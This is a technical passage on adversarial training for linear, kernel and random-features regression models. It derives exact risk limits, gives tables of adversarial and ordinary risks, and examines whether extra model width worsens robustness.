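Accepting a 0.06 increase in ordinary risk allows nearly four fifths of the possible reduction in adversarial risk. The rest requires a further increase in ordinary risk almost three times as large.

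For finite data, Javanmard and colleagues derive the exact limits of both risks when n and d grow in proportion. Their proof uses the convex Gaussian minimax theorem, a tool for optimization problems that contain a Gaussian matrix. They treat the residuals as separate variables and enforce the link to θ with a vector u of multipliers, so that the data matrix appears only in the term uᵀXz, where z is the rescaled error θ − β. The theorem allows them to replace this term with

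‖z‖⟨g, u⟩ + ‖u‖⟨h, z⟩,

where g and h are independent Gaussian vectors. The new problem contains n + d random numbers instead of nd, and the best directions of u and z follow directly. What remains is a minimax problem in five scalars. Its solution gives the limits of ‖θ − β‖ and ‖θ‖, and these determine both risks.

Javanmard and colleagues then keep the test radius at 0.5 and vary the training radius ε, which gives one curve for each ratio n/d. At ε = 0 the curves start at ordinary least squares, where both risks are 1 + 1/(n/d − 1) times those of the true function. The ordinary and adversarial risks there are 1.33 and 2.73 for n = 4d, 1.07 and 2.18 for n = 16d, and 1.02 and 2.08 for n = 64d. As n/d grows, the curves approach the optimal curve, and they prove that the curves reach every point on it in the limit. Simulations with d = 1,000 match the predictions closely.

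With little data, adversarial training can lower both the ordinary and the adversarial risk. For n between 0.6d and 0.9d, the ordinary risk falls as ε rises from zero to moderate values, most steeply when n is close to d. The benefit weakens for n above d, and at n = 10d the ordinary risk is almost flat near ε = 0 and then rises. A ridge penalty would behave similarly, since it reduces the noise that a model fits when data are scarce and mostly removes signal when they are plentiful. Whether making a model robust reduces its accuracy therefore depends on n/d as well as on the attack.

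Adversarial training also moves the double-descent peak. When ε is small, the ordinary risk peaks near d = n, as it does without an attacker, but a larger ε moves the peak to higher d/n. This is consistent with the interpolation threshold for ε, which is close to zero near d = n and increases with d/n, so a model trained against a stronger attack needs more features per sample to fit the labels.

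### Matching the penalty to the attack norm

The dual norm in the training loss suggests that a penalty should match the attack. *Robust Linear Regression* proves a version of this for unlimited Gaussian data, any attack norm and any input covariance. The model that minimizes

M² + ε²‖θ‖_*²

has an adversarial risk within a constant factor of the lowest possible. By the earlier comparison of this sum with the exact risk, the factor is at most 1.80. For Euclidean attacks on isotropic inputs, the rule gives c = 1/(1 + ε²). In the example with τ² = 0.5, its adversarial risk is 3% above the optimum at ε = 0.5 and 13% above it at ε = 1, so in this case the simple explicit penalty does much better than the guarantee.

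The paper also examines when requiring accuracy starts to reduce robustness. In the isotropic Euclidean case, the rule's model loses a fraction (ε²/(1 + ε²))² of the signal variance, or 4% at ε = 0.5. A learner who tolerates at least this loss can achieve near-optimal adversarial risk. A stricter accuracy requirement may reduce robustness, although at small radii the difference stays within the constant factor.

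Exact results on the choice of norm for finite data come from classification. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2026) study adversarially trained linear classifiers with an additional penalty λΣⱼ|θⱼ|^r. The inputs are isotropic Gaussian vectors, n and d grow in proportion, and the attack radius scales so that its effect on the output stays bounded. For coordinatewise attacks, whose dual norm is ‖θ‖₁, they compare r = 1, 2 and 3, using the best λ for each.

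The matching choice, r = 1, gives the lowest robust error when n/d is small and the attack is strong. Its advantage comes from leaving fewer inputs that the model classifies correctly but whose predicted label an attacker can flip. As n/d goes to zero, the share of such inputs vanishes only for r = 1. With weaker attacks or more data, the Euclidean penalty, r = 2, can do better. At n = d, the best exponent decreases smoothly from 2 to 1 as the attack radius grows, so it lies between the two standard choices at intermediate radii.

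Vilucchio and colleagues also consider attacks that may move further in some directions than in others, measured by the norm √(δᵀΣ_δδ). Penalizing the squared dual norm, θᵀΣ_δ⁻¹θ, gave a lower robust error than the ordinary Euclidean penalty, and the gap widened with the attack radius. A bound on the difference between training and test error offers an explanation. The adversarial part of the bound is proportional to ε times the largest dual norm that the penalty permits, so penalizing another norm may keep the weights small without limiting the attacker.

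The attack norm also determines how adversarial training changes ordinary accuracy. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) analyzes linear classifiers for two Gaussian clusters centered at opposite points. If the training data remain separable under attack, Euclidean adversarial training leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged, while coordinatewise training lowers it. A Euclidean attack subtracts the same amount, ε, from every margin of a unit-length θ, so the direction with the largest minimum margin stays the same. A coordinatewise attack subtracts ε‖θ‖₁, which depends on the direction. If the data are not separable, Euclidean training improves ordinary accuracy, while coordinatewise training first improves it and then reduces it as the attack radius grows.

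### Perturbing features instead of inputs

For a kernel model, adversarial training on the inputs remains convex in f, but finding the worst δᵢ is a non-concave maximization without a general solution. The 2025 method of Ribeiro and colleagues avoids this step by perturbing the feature vector φ(xᵢ), in which f is linear. With perturbations of norm at most ρ, training minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ (|yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| + ρ‖f‖)²,

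which is the linear problem with the kernel norm in place of ‖θ‖.

To solve it, they use the identity that (a + b)² is the smallest value of a²/η + b²/(1 − η) over η between 0 and 1. This turns the loss into a sum of squares with one auxiliary number η per example. The algorithm alternates between updating these numbers and solving a weighted kernel ridge regression. Let eᵢ be the current residuals and ē their mean absolute value. Then example i gets the weight

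wᵢ = 1 + ρ‖f‖/|eᵢ|,

and the ridge penalty per sample becomes

μ = ρ² + ρē/‖f‖.

A small constant prevents the weights from diverging when a residual approaches zero. Each round takes about n³ operations, as in ordinary kernel ridge regression, and a few rounds are usually enough.

In the formula for μ, noisy labels raise the penalty because they leave large residuals, while a strong signal lowers it because fitting it requires a large ‖f‖. Suppose the true function has norm R and the kernel satisfies K(x, x) = 1. The best bound for kernel ridge regression that does not depend on d requires a penalty proportional to τ/(R√n), and setting this penalty requires knowing the noise-to-signal ratio τ/R. A feature radius proportional to 1/√n produces about the same penalty without that knowledge. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the mean squared error at the training inputs, measured against the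 true function, is then of order τR/√n. Their bound for ridge regression with a penalty chosen without knowing τ/R is of order (τ² + R²)/√n.

The guarantee applies to ordinary error and is weak in the proportional limit. A linear target of variance 1 has a norm of about √(2d) under the ReLU kernel on the unit sphere, so the bound is of order τ√(d/n) and vanishes only when n is much larger than d. On standard regression datasets, the method with its default radius matched or outperformed kernel ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty.

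As before, this loss also bounds the damage from any input attack that moves the feature vector by at most ρ. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/s²), a perturbation of length ε moves the feature vector by

√(2 − 2exp(−ε²/s²)),

which is about √2·ε/s for small ε and never exceeds √2. The converse does not hold, because most perturbations in feature space correspond to no input at all, so the method also defends against attacks that nobody could carry out. A radius that shrinks like 1/√n protects only against input attacks that shrink at the same rate. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed ρ when the aim is robustness.

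The interpolation threshold applies here too. For the ReLU kernel in the example with n = 1,000, d = 2n and τ² = 0.5, the threshold is about ρ = 0.0066, based on the linearized kernel matrix. Covering input attacks of size 0.2 takes ρ = 0.2/√d ≈ 0.0045, which is below the threshold, so training at that radius returns the exact interpolator. This does less harm than in linear regression because of the kernel's built-in ridge. A radius of 1/√n would be about five times the threshold.

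Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on Abalone, a standard regression dataset, under input attacks. The table gives the share of variance explained. A negative value means predicting the mean would have been better.

| Training method | No attack | Euclidean attack, radius 0.1 | Coordinatewise attack, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature perturbations, ρ proportional to 1/√n | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
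| Feature perturbations, ρ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature perturbations, ρ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input perturbations, Euclidean | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input perturbations, coordinatewise | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

The default radius improved robustness without visibly reducing ordinary accuracy. The largest radius gave the best result under the strongest attack but lost a third of the explained variance on clean data. Training on perturbed inputs barely improved on kernel ridge regression, even against the type of attack used in training. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature version is easier to optimize. If so, the comparison reflects how well each problem was solved, and solving the input version exactly might give considerably better results.

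## The exact risk of adversarially trained random features

For random features models with a ReLU, Hassani and Javanmard (*Annals of Statistics*, 2024) give a formula for the worst input perturbation in the proportional limit. The formula is correct up to a vanishing error, and they use it to derive the exact adversarial risk of the trained model.

The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, and the labels are y = ⟨β, x⟩ + ξ with ‖β‖ = 1 and Gaussian noise ξ of variance τ². The model has N random unit weight vectors wⱼ, which form the rows of an N × d matrix W, and its activation is the shifted ReLU σ(z) = max(z, 0) − 1/√(2π). Adversarial training fits the output weights a against input perturbations of radius ε, and the attacker uses the same radius at test time. As d grows, N/d tends to ψ₁, n/d tends to ψ₂, and ε stays fixed.

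### The worst perturbation

The ReLU is linear above zero and constant below it. If δ moves none of the values ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ across zero, the output changes by exactly ⟨∇f(x), δ⟩, where

∇f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ, summed over the neurons with ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ > 0.

Some neurons do switch on or off. Hassani and Javanmard bound their number by splitting them into two groups:

- **Neurons that start within d^(−1/3) of zero.** Each ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ is a standard Gaussian variable, so about d^(2/3) neurons start this close, up to a logarithm.
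- **Neurons that start farther away and still cross zero.** The perturbation has to shift each of these by more than d^(−1/3). The squared shifts of all neurons add up to ‖Wδ‖², which is at most ‖W‖²ε². Since ‖W‖ stays bounded when N/d is fixed, at most order d^(2/3) neurons can cross.

For a neuron that switches, the linear formula is wrong by at most |aⱼ|·|⟨wⱼ, δ⟩|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these errors add up to at most the largest |aⱼ|, times the square root of the number of neurons that switch, times ‖Wδ‖. If no output weight exceeds order √(log d/d), the total is of order log d/d^(1/6) and vanishes in the limit. The worst residual is then

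|y − f(x)| + ε‖∇f(x)‖.

As in a linear model, the attacker reaches it by moving a distance ε along the gradient or against it.

The last step is to show that training produces no large output weight. The argument adds one neuron with a fresh random weight vector to a trained model. The derivative of the loss with respect to the new output weight is the average, over the training points, of the residual times the new feature. The shift of the ReLU gives the new feature mean zero, so this derivative has typical size 1/√d. Hassani and Javanmard also add a tiny ridge penalty, which guarantees the loss a minimum curvature, so the new weight cannot be much larger than the derivative. Since the order of the neurons is arbitrary, the same bound holds for all of them.

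The proven rate, log d/d^(1/6), is so slow that it stays above 1 until d reaches about 24 million, and therefore the proof cannot explain accuracy at ordinary sizes. The evidence for that accuracy comes from simulations with d = 100 and n = 300, where the average risks after gradient descent on the adversarial loss lay close to the theoretical curves.

### One gradient norm for almost every input

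The gradient norm in this formula depends on which neurons are active at x. In high dimension this dependence disappears. The indicator that neuron j is active splits into a constant 1/2, a linear part ⟨wⱼ, x⟩/√(2π) and a remainder, and the gradient splits in the same way:

- The constant gives ½Wᵀa, which is the same for every input.
- The linear part gives a vector that depends on x, but its squared length is close to ‖a‖²/(2π) for almost every x.
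- The remainder gives a vector with squared length close to (1/4 − 1/(2π))‖a‖².

The three vectors are nearly orthogonal, so their squared lengths add up to

¼(‖Wᵀa‖² + ‖a‖²).

In their 2022 preprint, Hassani and Javanmard bound the third vector by a vanishing quantity. This estimate needs correcting because it omits the terms that pair each neuron with itself. These terms add up to the squared length given above, which varies little between inputs, so the conclusion should still hold.

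Hassani and Javanmard write the average squared gradient norm as ‖Ja‖². The matrix J is the symmetric square root of the N × N matrix with entries

(J²)ⱼₖ = ⟨wⱼ, wₖ⟩ · (π − arccos⟨wⱼ, wₖ⟩)/(2π).

The second factor is the probability that neurons j and k are both active. It is 1/2 when j = k and about 1/4 + ⟨wⱼ, wₖ⟩/(2π) otherwise. Substituting these values gives

J² ≈ ¼(WWᵀ + I) + 11ᵀ/(2πd),

where 11ᵀ is the matrix of ones. The last term contributes (Σⱼaⱼ)²/(2πd) to ‖Ja‖². It would matter if the output weights had a sum of order √d, so the proof adds a second small penalty that keeps the sum below that order. What remains is the expression for the ReLU's gradient energy used earlier for memorization.

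These estimates hold for a fixed a, whereas the trained a depends on the data. For a fixed a, a given training point has an atypical gradient norm with probability of order 1/d, up to logarithms. A list of values that comes close to every possible a is exponentially long in d, so this probability is too large to exclude exceptions for all of them. Hassani and Javanmard prove something weaker that is sufficient: for all a at once, the fraction of atypical training points vanishes. For a fixed a, the probability that n/√(log d) points are atypical together is roughly exp(−n√(log d)), which is small enough to sum over the whole list. The few exceptions barely affect the average loss. Adversarial training therefore minimizes, in the limit,

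(1/n) Σᵢ (|yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| + ε‖Ja‖)².

This is the loss of an adversarially trained linear model, with the gradient norm ‖Ja‖ in place of the norm of the weights.

### Gaussian equivalence with the attack in the loss

The features are still nonlinear in x. Gaussian equivalence replaces them by u = ½Wx + μ⋆g, with independent Gaussian noise g and μ⋆² ≈ 0.091. For fixed output weights, all of them small, a central limit theorem shows that f(x) and ⟨β, x⟩ are jointly Gaussian in the limit. The residual is then Gaussian with variance

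M² = τ² + ‖½Wᵀa − β‖² + μ⋆²‖a‖².

This is the ordinary risk. The three terms are the label noise, the misfit between the linear part of the model and the target, and the variance of the model's nonlinear part, which acts as noise because the target is linear. The adversarial risk is

M² + ε²‖Ja‖² + 2√(2/π)·ε·M‖Ja‖.

The middle term in the preprint contains aᵀJa, but it should contain ‖Ja‖², or aᵀJ²a, because J is defined as a square root. The final theorem is consistent with this correction. An appendix repeats the error and omits the factor √(2/π). The introduction defines ψ₁ as N/n, but the theorem's assumptions use N/d, as we do here.

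An attack on the Gaussian features alone would use the gradient ½Wᵀa, whose squared norm is ¼‖a‖² smaller than that of the true gradient.

The trained weights depend on all n feature vectors, so a central limit theorem for fixed weights is not enough. Hassani and Javanmard replace the true features in the training set with Gaussian ones, one sample at a time, and show that each replacement changes the minimum of the loss by much less than 1/n. The weights trained without sample k do not depend on it. Adding the sample back moves these weights by only about 1/√d, so a quadratic approximation describes the change in the rest of the loss. The new minimum then depends on the sample's feature vector only through its inner product with the old weights and a few quadratic forms. These quantities have the same limits for the true and Gaussian features.

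Hu and Lu proved this kind of equivalence for ordinary training in 2020, but their theorem assumes an odd activation with three bounded derivatives, and the ReLU satisfies neither condition. Hassani and Javanmard use a different central limit theorem, which does not need an odd activation. The adversarial loss also has an extra term containing the product |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|·‖Ja‖, which has a kink where the residual is zero. They write the product as the square root of its square, add a small constant under the root to smooth the kink, and let the constant go to zero at the end.

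Equal minimum losses do not imply equal risks, so Hassani and Javanmard add small penalties on ‖a‖² and ‖½Wᵀa − β‖². The derivative of the minimum loss with respect to a penalty's weight equals the penalized quantity at the minimizer. If the minimum losses agree for all small penalty weights, these quantities agree too, and so does M. A third penalty would give the same result for ‖Ja‖.

### From a random matrix to two random vectors

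The Gaussian problem still contains nN random features. The convex Gaussian min-max theorem, already mentioned for linear regression, reduces this number to n + N. It applies to problems of the form

min over z, max over v of vᵀGz + φ(z, v),

where G is an n × N matrix of independent standard Gaussian variables and φ is convex in z and concave in v. As before, replacing vᵀGz with ‖z‖⟨g, v⟩ + ‖v‖⟨h, z⟩, where g and h are independent Gaussian vectors, gives a simpler problem. If the value of the simpler problem converges to a constant, the value of the original one converges to the same constant.

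The comparison goes back to an inequality of Gordon. For fixed z and v, the term vᵀGz is Gaussian with variance ‖z‖²‖v‖². After adding ‖z‖‖v‖ times one more independent Gaussian variable, it has the same variance as the replacement. For two pairs (z, v) and (z′, v′), the covariance of the original term, with this addition, exceeds that of the replacement by

(‖z‖‖z′‖ − ⟨z, z′⟩)(‖v‖‖v′‖ − ⟨v, v′⟩).

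This difference is never negative, and it is zero when z = z′. Gordon's inequality then implies that the original value is unlikely to fall much below that of the simpler problem. If φ is convex in z and concave in v, one can exchange the minimum and the maximum and apply the inequality again with the roles reversed to get the matching upper bound.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi had used the theorem for adversarially trained linear classifiers. Random features add two difficulties, namely that the features are correlated and that the matrix J appears in the loss. The first disappears after a change of variables. Let C = ¼WWᵀ + μ⋆²I be the covariance matrix of the Gaussian features. Since the label and the features are jointly Gaussian, the label splits into its best linear prediction and an independent remainder:

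y = ⟨a₀, u⟩ + M₀ξ′, with a₀ = ½C⁻¹Wβ and a standard Gaussian variable ξ′.

The constant M₀² is the lowest ordinary risk that any output weights can achieve, even with unlimited data. With κ = 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, its limit is

M₀² = τ² + 1 − ψ₁(1 − κ·m(κ)),

where m is the Marčenko–Pastur function from the ridge regression example, with ψ₁ in place of d/n. The excess over the label noise is 0.45 for N = d, 0.14 for N = 3d and 0.04 for N = 10d.

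Now let z = C^(1/2)(a − a₀). The ordinary risk becomes M² = M₀² + ‖z‖², and the vector of training residuals is e = M₀ξ′ − Gz, with independent entries in G. To apply the theorem, treat e as a separate variable and let v be the multipliers that enforce this equation. After the replacement, the Gaussian vectors M₀ξ′ and ‖z‖g combine into one vector whose entries have variance M². Call it Mg. The maximum over v then leaves a single constraint, and the whole problem is to minimize

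(1/n) Σᵢ (|eᵢ| + ε‖Ja‖)² subject to ‖e − Mg‖ ≤ ⟨h, z⟩.

Each Mgᵢ has the distribution of the model's error on a fresh input, and eᵢ is the model's error on training input i. The constraint limits how much training can make the errors on the training set differ from errors on fresh data. Weights that fit the noise well have a large ⟨h, z⟩, but they also have a large ‖z‖, which raises M, and usually have a large gradient norm.

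### The limiting risk

For given output weights, the best residuals follow from a short calculation. Let t be a number that grows as the constraint loosens. Then eᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the size

(M|gᵢ| − tε‖Ja‖)/(1 + t),

or is zero if this expression is negative. Training therefore shrinks every error and removes the small ones entirely. With ν = tε‖Ja‖/M, the model exactly fits the samples with |gᵢ| ≤ ν, and their share is erf(ν/√2), the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies between −ν and ν.

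For the weights, the solution has the form

(C + ηJ²)a = ½Wβ + ρC^(1/2)h/√d.

Without the last term, these weights minimize M² + η‖Ja‖², the ordinary risk plus a penalty on the gradient energy. The last term, of size ρ, comes from finite data. Adversarial training of random features thus acts like a ridge penalty on the gradient, and the data and the attack determine its strength η.

The adversarial risk converges in probability to

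M²·(1 + r² + 2√(2/π)·r), where r = ν/t.

The ratio r compares the attacker's largest shift of the output, ε‖Ja‖, with the root-mean-square error M. Hassani and Javanmard's theorem gives M and r through an optimization problem that maximizes over three scalars and minimizes over two, and contains a one-dimensional search. The table lists the paper's symbols, some of which have other meanings elsewhere in this text.

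| Symbol in the theorem | Meaning |
|---|---|
| σ² | Lowest ordinary risk within reach, M₀² |
| α | Size of the excess error, so M² = M₀² + α² |
| τ_g | Root-mean-square gap between training errors and fresh errors, times √(d/n) |
| β | Multiplier that links the residuals to the weights; t = τ_g/β |
| γ | Multiplier for the gradient norm, equal to ε times the mean of \|eᵢ\| + ε‖Ja‖ |
| τ_q | Multiplier that fixes α |
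| λ (inner search) | 1/(1 + η) |
| ν | Threshold below which training removes an error |

### Computing the solution

Hassani and Javanmard suggest running gradient descent on the small problem, or setting its derivatives to zero and solving the resulting equations. The second method gives five equations for t, ν, M, η and ρ. Let p = 1 − erf(ν/√2) be the share of samples that the model does not fit exactly, T the trace of C(C + ηJ²)⁻¹, and D² the mean of (eᵢ − Mgᵢ)².

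1. 1 − p/(1 + t) = T/n
2. ρ = √(nd)·D/T
3. M² = M₀² + ‖C^(1/2)(a − a₀)‖²
4. νM = tε‖Ja‖
5. η = ε(mean|eᵢ| + ε‖Ja‖)·t / (‖Ja‖·T/n)

The trace T is the effective number of parameters. Without an attack and with N < n, the first equation reduces to t/(1 + t) = N/n, which is the usual shrinkage of residuals in least squares. With unlimited data, the fifth equation gives the same penalty found earlier for linear models.

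In the limit, C is ¼(WWᵀ + κI) and J² is ¼(WWᵀ + I), so every quantity is an average over the eigenvalues of WWᵀ. These can come from the Marčenko–Pastur law or from a single large random W. A simple way to solve the equations is to guess η and ν, find t from the first equation, and find M from the second and third, which together are linear in M². The last two equations are then used to correct the guesses.

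For N = n = 3d, τ² = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, the solution has t ≈ 0.55, ν ≈ 0.26 and η ≈ 0.50, and gives these values:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Lowest ordinary risk within reach, M₀² | 0.64 |
| Ordinary risk, M² | 1.03 |
| – from label noise | 0.50 |
| – from misfit of the linear part | 0.34 |
| – from the nonlinear part | 0.19 |
| Gradient norm, ‖Ja‖ | 0.95 |
| Share of training labels fitted exactly | 20% |
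| Adversarial loss on the training set | 0.86 |
| Adversarial risk | 2.03 |

At this width, ordinary training without a ridge would have unbounded risk, since N = n is the double-descent peak. The attack term prevents this by limiting the effective number of parameters to about 1.45d out of 3d. The adversarial risk is still more than twice the training loss and exceeds the zero predictor's risk of 1.5. The term ¼‖a‖², which an attack on the Gaussian model would omit, makes up 56% of the squared gradient norm.

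The solution gives M and ‖Ja‖ separately, so it also determines the adversarial risk at other attack radii. At a test radius of 0.1, the same model's adversarial risk is about 1.19.

### Where the proof uses its assumptions

The proof sends the auxiliary penalties to zero only after d has gone to infinity, so it gives the risk under a vanishingly small ridge, while the theorem is stated for training without one. The difference probably does not matter when ε > 0, because J² is at least about ¼I and the attack term alone therefore keeps ‖a‖ bounded.

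If we repeat the count of switching neurons for a general attack radius ε, we find that the error of the linear formula for the attack, relative to ε, is of order (ε/√d)^(1/3), up to logarithms. The formula can therefore remain accurate if ε grows slowly with d, but not if ε is proportional to √d. At that radius, a perturbation can shift the inputs of a constant fraction of the neurons by order 1, and many of them switch, so the exact risk would need a different calculation.

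**The activation.** A smooth activation with a bounded second derivative makes the first step easier, because the curvature of f within the attack radius contributes at most the largest |aⱼ| times a constant. The constants change, however. Apart from the term with the matrix of ones, J² becomes

μ₁²WWᵀ + (E[σ′(G)²] − μ₁²)I,

with a standard Gaussian variable G, and C becomes μ₁²WWᵀ + μ⋆²I. The factors of 2/π in the theorem are specific to the ReLU. With an even activation such as |z| minus its mean, μ₁ is zero, so M₀² equals the risk of the zero predictor.

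The first step of the argument fails for a step activation function. The function's gradient is zero wherever it exists, so the formula would wrongly predict complete robustness. A perturbation of fixed length can switch about √d neurons, each of which changes the output by about 1/√d. If these changes have the same sign, the output changes by an amount of order 1.

The proof assumes a linear target so that the label is jointly Gaussian with the features. Mei and Montanari found that the nonlinear part of a target acts like label noise in the ordinary risk. The same may hold under attack if that part is nearly Gaussian, as it is for a quadratic form spread over many directions. But for a target such as ⟨β, x⟩³, the part that the model cannot learn is a non-Gaussian function of a single direction, so the mean absolute residual is no longer √(2/π)·M. That part also depends on ⟨β, x⟩, whereas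 the proof treats the remainder M₀ξ′ as independent of the features.

Gaussian inputs make every ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ Gaussian, and random first-layer weight vectors make the direction of β irrelevant, so M₀ depends only on ψ₁ and τ². The weight vectors must also be almost orthogonal, both for the gradient norm to be nearly the same at all inputs and for the central limit theorem to apply. A trained first layer may not satisfy this condition, because its weight vectors can align with the target and with each other.

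## What the exact risk says about width, noise and attack size

The formula for adversarially trained random features gives the risk as a function of the width N/n, the sample ratio n/d, the noise variance τ² and the attack radius ε. Hassani and Javanmard plot the risk against width and describe how the curve changes as the attack gets stronger. The values below come from solving the five equations that determine the limit, with ‖β‖ = 1 and the same attack radius in training and testing. At width zero the model outputs zero, so every curve starts at a risk of 1 + τ².

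### The risk curves

When the attack size ε is near 0, the risk follows the double-descent curve of ordinary training and is lowest at infinite width. For n = 3d, the lowest risk is 0.69 with label noise τ² = 0.5 and 0.03 without label noise.

Even a weak attack can change the width that minimizes the risk. For n = 3d, no noise and ε up to 0.5, Hassani and Javanmard find that the best width is finite, with N/n above 1, and that the risk rises beyond it. With noise (τ² = 0.5), they find the same pattern only for ε up to 0.05. The table gives the adversarial risk for n = 3d and ε = 0.1.

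| Noise variance | N = 2n | N = 3n | N = 5n | N = 10n | Infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ² = 0 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| τ² = 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.35 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.50 |

In the noiseless row, the true function has an adversarial risk of 0.01. The trained model's risk is much higher even at the best width, and an infinitely wide model does no better than predicting zero.

With more data per dimension, the effect of width looks simpler. At ε = 0.1 and n/d of 100 or 1,000, Hassani and Javanmard report that the risk increases with width over the entire plotted range in one of their noise settings. Judging by the formula, this appears to be the noiseless setting. For n = 100d and τ² = 0, the risk is about 0.08 at N = n, 0.21 at N = 2n, 0.51 at N = 5n and 0.72 at N = 10n. At smaller widths it first falls, from 1 at width zero to below 0.05 near N = n/2, but almost all of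 this drop happens while N is a few multiples of d, at the extreme left of such a plot. With τ² = 0.5, the risk falls from 1.42 at N = 2n to 1.21 at N = 3n and then rises to 1.32 at N = 10n.

For ε of 1 or more, the curve has a different shape at all three noise levels that Hassani and Javanmard plot for n = 3d. The risk rises to a peak somewhere above N = n and then declines, and a stronger attack moves the peak to larger widths. The risk never drops below 1 + τ², so adversarial training gives a model that is worse than the zero predictor at every width, which they call somewhat surprising.

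In simulations with d = 100, n = 300 and τ² = 0.5, the average risks stay close to these curves at every attack radius tested, including ε = 1 and ε = 2, where extra width visibly raises the risk. The 2022 preprint reports 20 trials per average in the text but 100 in the figure caption. Either number is enough to show the overall shape, but not to judge small deviations from the curve.

### What a wider model gains and loses

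The closed form splits the adversarial risk into the ordinary risk and the risk added by the gradient. The table shows both at increasing model widths for a strong attack (ε = 1), with n = 3d and τ² = 0.5. The zero predictor's risk is 1.50.

| N/n | Labels fitted exactly | Training loss under attack | Ordinary risk | Gradient norm | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.44 | 1.24 | 0.27 | 1.78 |
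| 3 | 39% | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.72 | 2.78 |
| 5 | 71% | 0.69 | 1.14 | 0.75 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 93% | 0.37 | 1.24 | 0.60 | 2.67 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.04 | 1.46 | 0.20 | 1.89 |

Adding features makes the model steeper up to about N = 5n. At N = n there are too few features to fit the noisy labels without a large gradient norm, so training mostly shrinks the output and the gradient norm stays small. At N = 3n the model can fit many labels exactly. Each of these fits lowers the training loss by more than the steeper gradient raises it, so the gradient norm nearly triples. On fresh inputs, the ordinary risk falls only from 1.24 to 1.07, while the amount the attack adds to it rises from 0.54 to 1.71.

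Past the peak, the model can fit the labels with a shallower function, so its gradient norm falls and the attack does less damage. But the ordinary risk rises toward 1.5 because the model also gradually captures less of the signal.

The training loss falls at every step, from 1.44 to 0.04, while the adversarial risk rises and then only partly comes back down, so the rise can't be detected from the training loss.

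### Why the training loss stops controlling the risk

Under adversarial training, a very wide model fits all the labels. The training loss is then ε²‖Ja‖², so training finds the exact fit with the smallest gradient norm. The squared gradient norm is ‖θ‖² + ¼‖a‖², where θ = ½Wᵀa is the linear part of the model.

Whatever θ leaves unexplained, the nonlinear part of the features has to fit. This part behaves like N independent noise terms of variance μ⋆² per sample. When N is much larger than n, fitting the residuals y − Xθ with it takes output weights of squared norm about ‖y − Xθ‖²/(μ⋆²N). Training thus minimizes, approximately,

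‖θ‖² + ‖y − Xθ‖²/(4μ⋆²N).

This is ridge regression with penalty λ = 4μ⋆²N, or about 0.36N. Ordinary training instead finds the exact fit with the smallest ‖a‖, and its built-in ridge stays at about 0.36d at any width. The penalty under adversarial training grows in proportion to the width and removes the linear part in the limit, so the risk tends to 1 + τ² for every positive ε.

The resulting function resembles the one built from cones, with values close to zero at a typical new input. Perturbing the training inputs doesn't reveal these near-zero values, because the perturbations are far shorter than the distance between training inputs. The function barely changes within the attack radius of a training input, so it counts as a robust fit of the training data even though it has learned nothing about β.

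The same argument qualifies the result for ε near 0. An infinitely wide model has the lowest risk if ε is exactly zero. Hassani and Javanmard used a tiny positive value for numerical stability, and the risk of an exact minimizer at any positive value would eventually return to 1 + τ² as the width grows. Gradient descent from zero weights would probably not show this return in a run of ordinary length. It first approaches the fit with the smallest ‖a‖, and when ε is tiny, the gradient that would move it away from that fit is very small.

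### Is width to blame?

The 2022 preprint says that "in general" more overparameterization worsens the robust error of these models. The abstract of Hassani and Javanmard's published version says only that high overparameterization "can hurt". This weaker claim is easier to defend because the effect depends on the estimator, the attack size and the target.

The estimator has no ridge penalty and no early stopping. At infinite width, one can compare it with ordinary training on the same features, again for n = 3d:

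| Setting | Adversarial training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1, τ² = 0 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| ε = 0.1, τ² = 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| ε = 0.5, τ² = 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.54 |

Under the weak attack, the ordinarily trained model of infinite width does far better than adversarial training at any width in the earlier table. The features are the same in both columns, so their number can't explain the difference. At ε = 0.5, ordinary training fits too steep a function, but a well-chosen ridge penalty on the output weights lowers its risk to 1.30, compared with 2.03 for adversarial training at N = n. With a tuned ridge, the risk can't exceed 1 + τ² at any width, because a very large penalty turns every model into the zero predictor, which has that risk. This bound alone would remove the peak under strong attacks.

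The most striking plots also use an attack so strong that a predictor can improve little on predicting zero. In the talk *Overparametrization and Robustness*, Hassani (2022) illustrated the harm of overparameterization with the curve for ε = 1 and labeled its minimum "zero overparam". That minimum is the zero predictor, which even the best linear predictor barely beats at this radius when τ² = 0.5. More improvement is possible without noise, where halving the true function gives a risk of 0.90, compared with 1 for the zero predictor. In such a setting, a minimum at zero width is due more to the attack than to overparameterization.

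This objection depends on keeping the original label fixed while the input moves. Under attacks orthogonal to β, the true function remains far better than the zero predictor even at ε = 1, but a very wide adversarially trained model fails to learn it. The objection also doesn't apply to weak attacks. At ε = 0.1 without noise, the true function is nearly perfect, but the wide model still ends up with the same risk as the zero predictor.

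Extra width helps little when the target is linear, because random features need only enough neurons to represent the d coordinates of β. At N = 3d, the lowest achievable ordinary risk is 0.14 above the label noise, so further widening can reduce it by at most 0.14. A nonlinear target wouldn't change this in the proportional limit, where its nonlinear part acts much like label noise. To test whether width helps with a nonlinear target, n and N would have to grow faster than d, for example like d² for a quadratic target. There appears to be no exact analysis of adversarial training at that scale.

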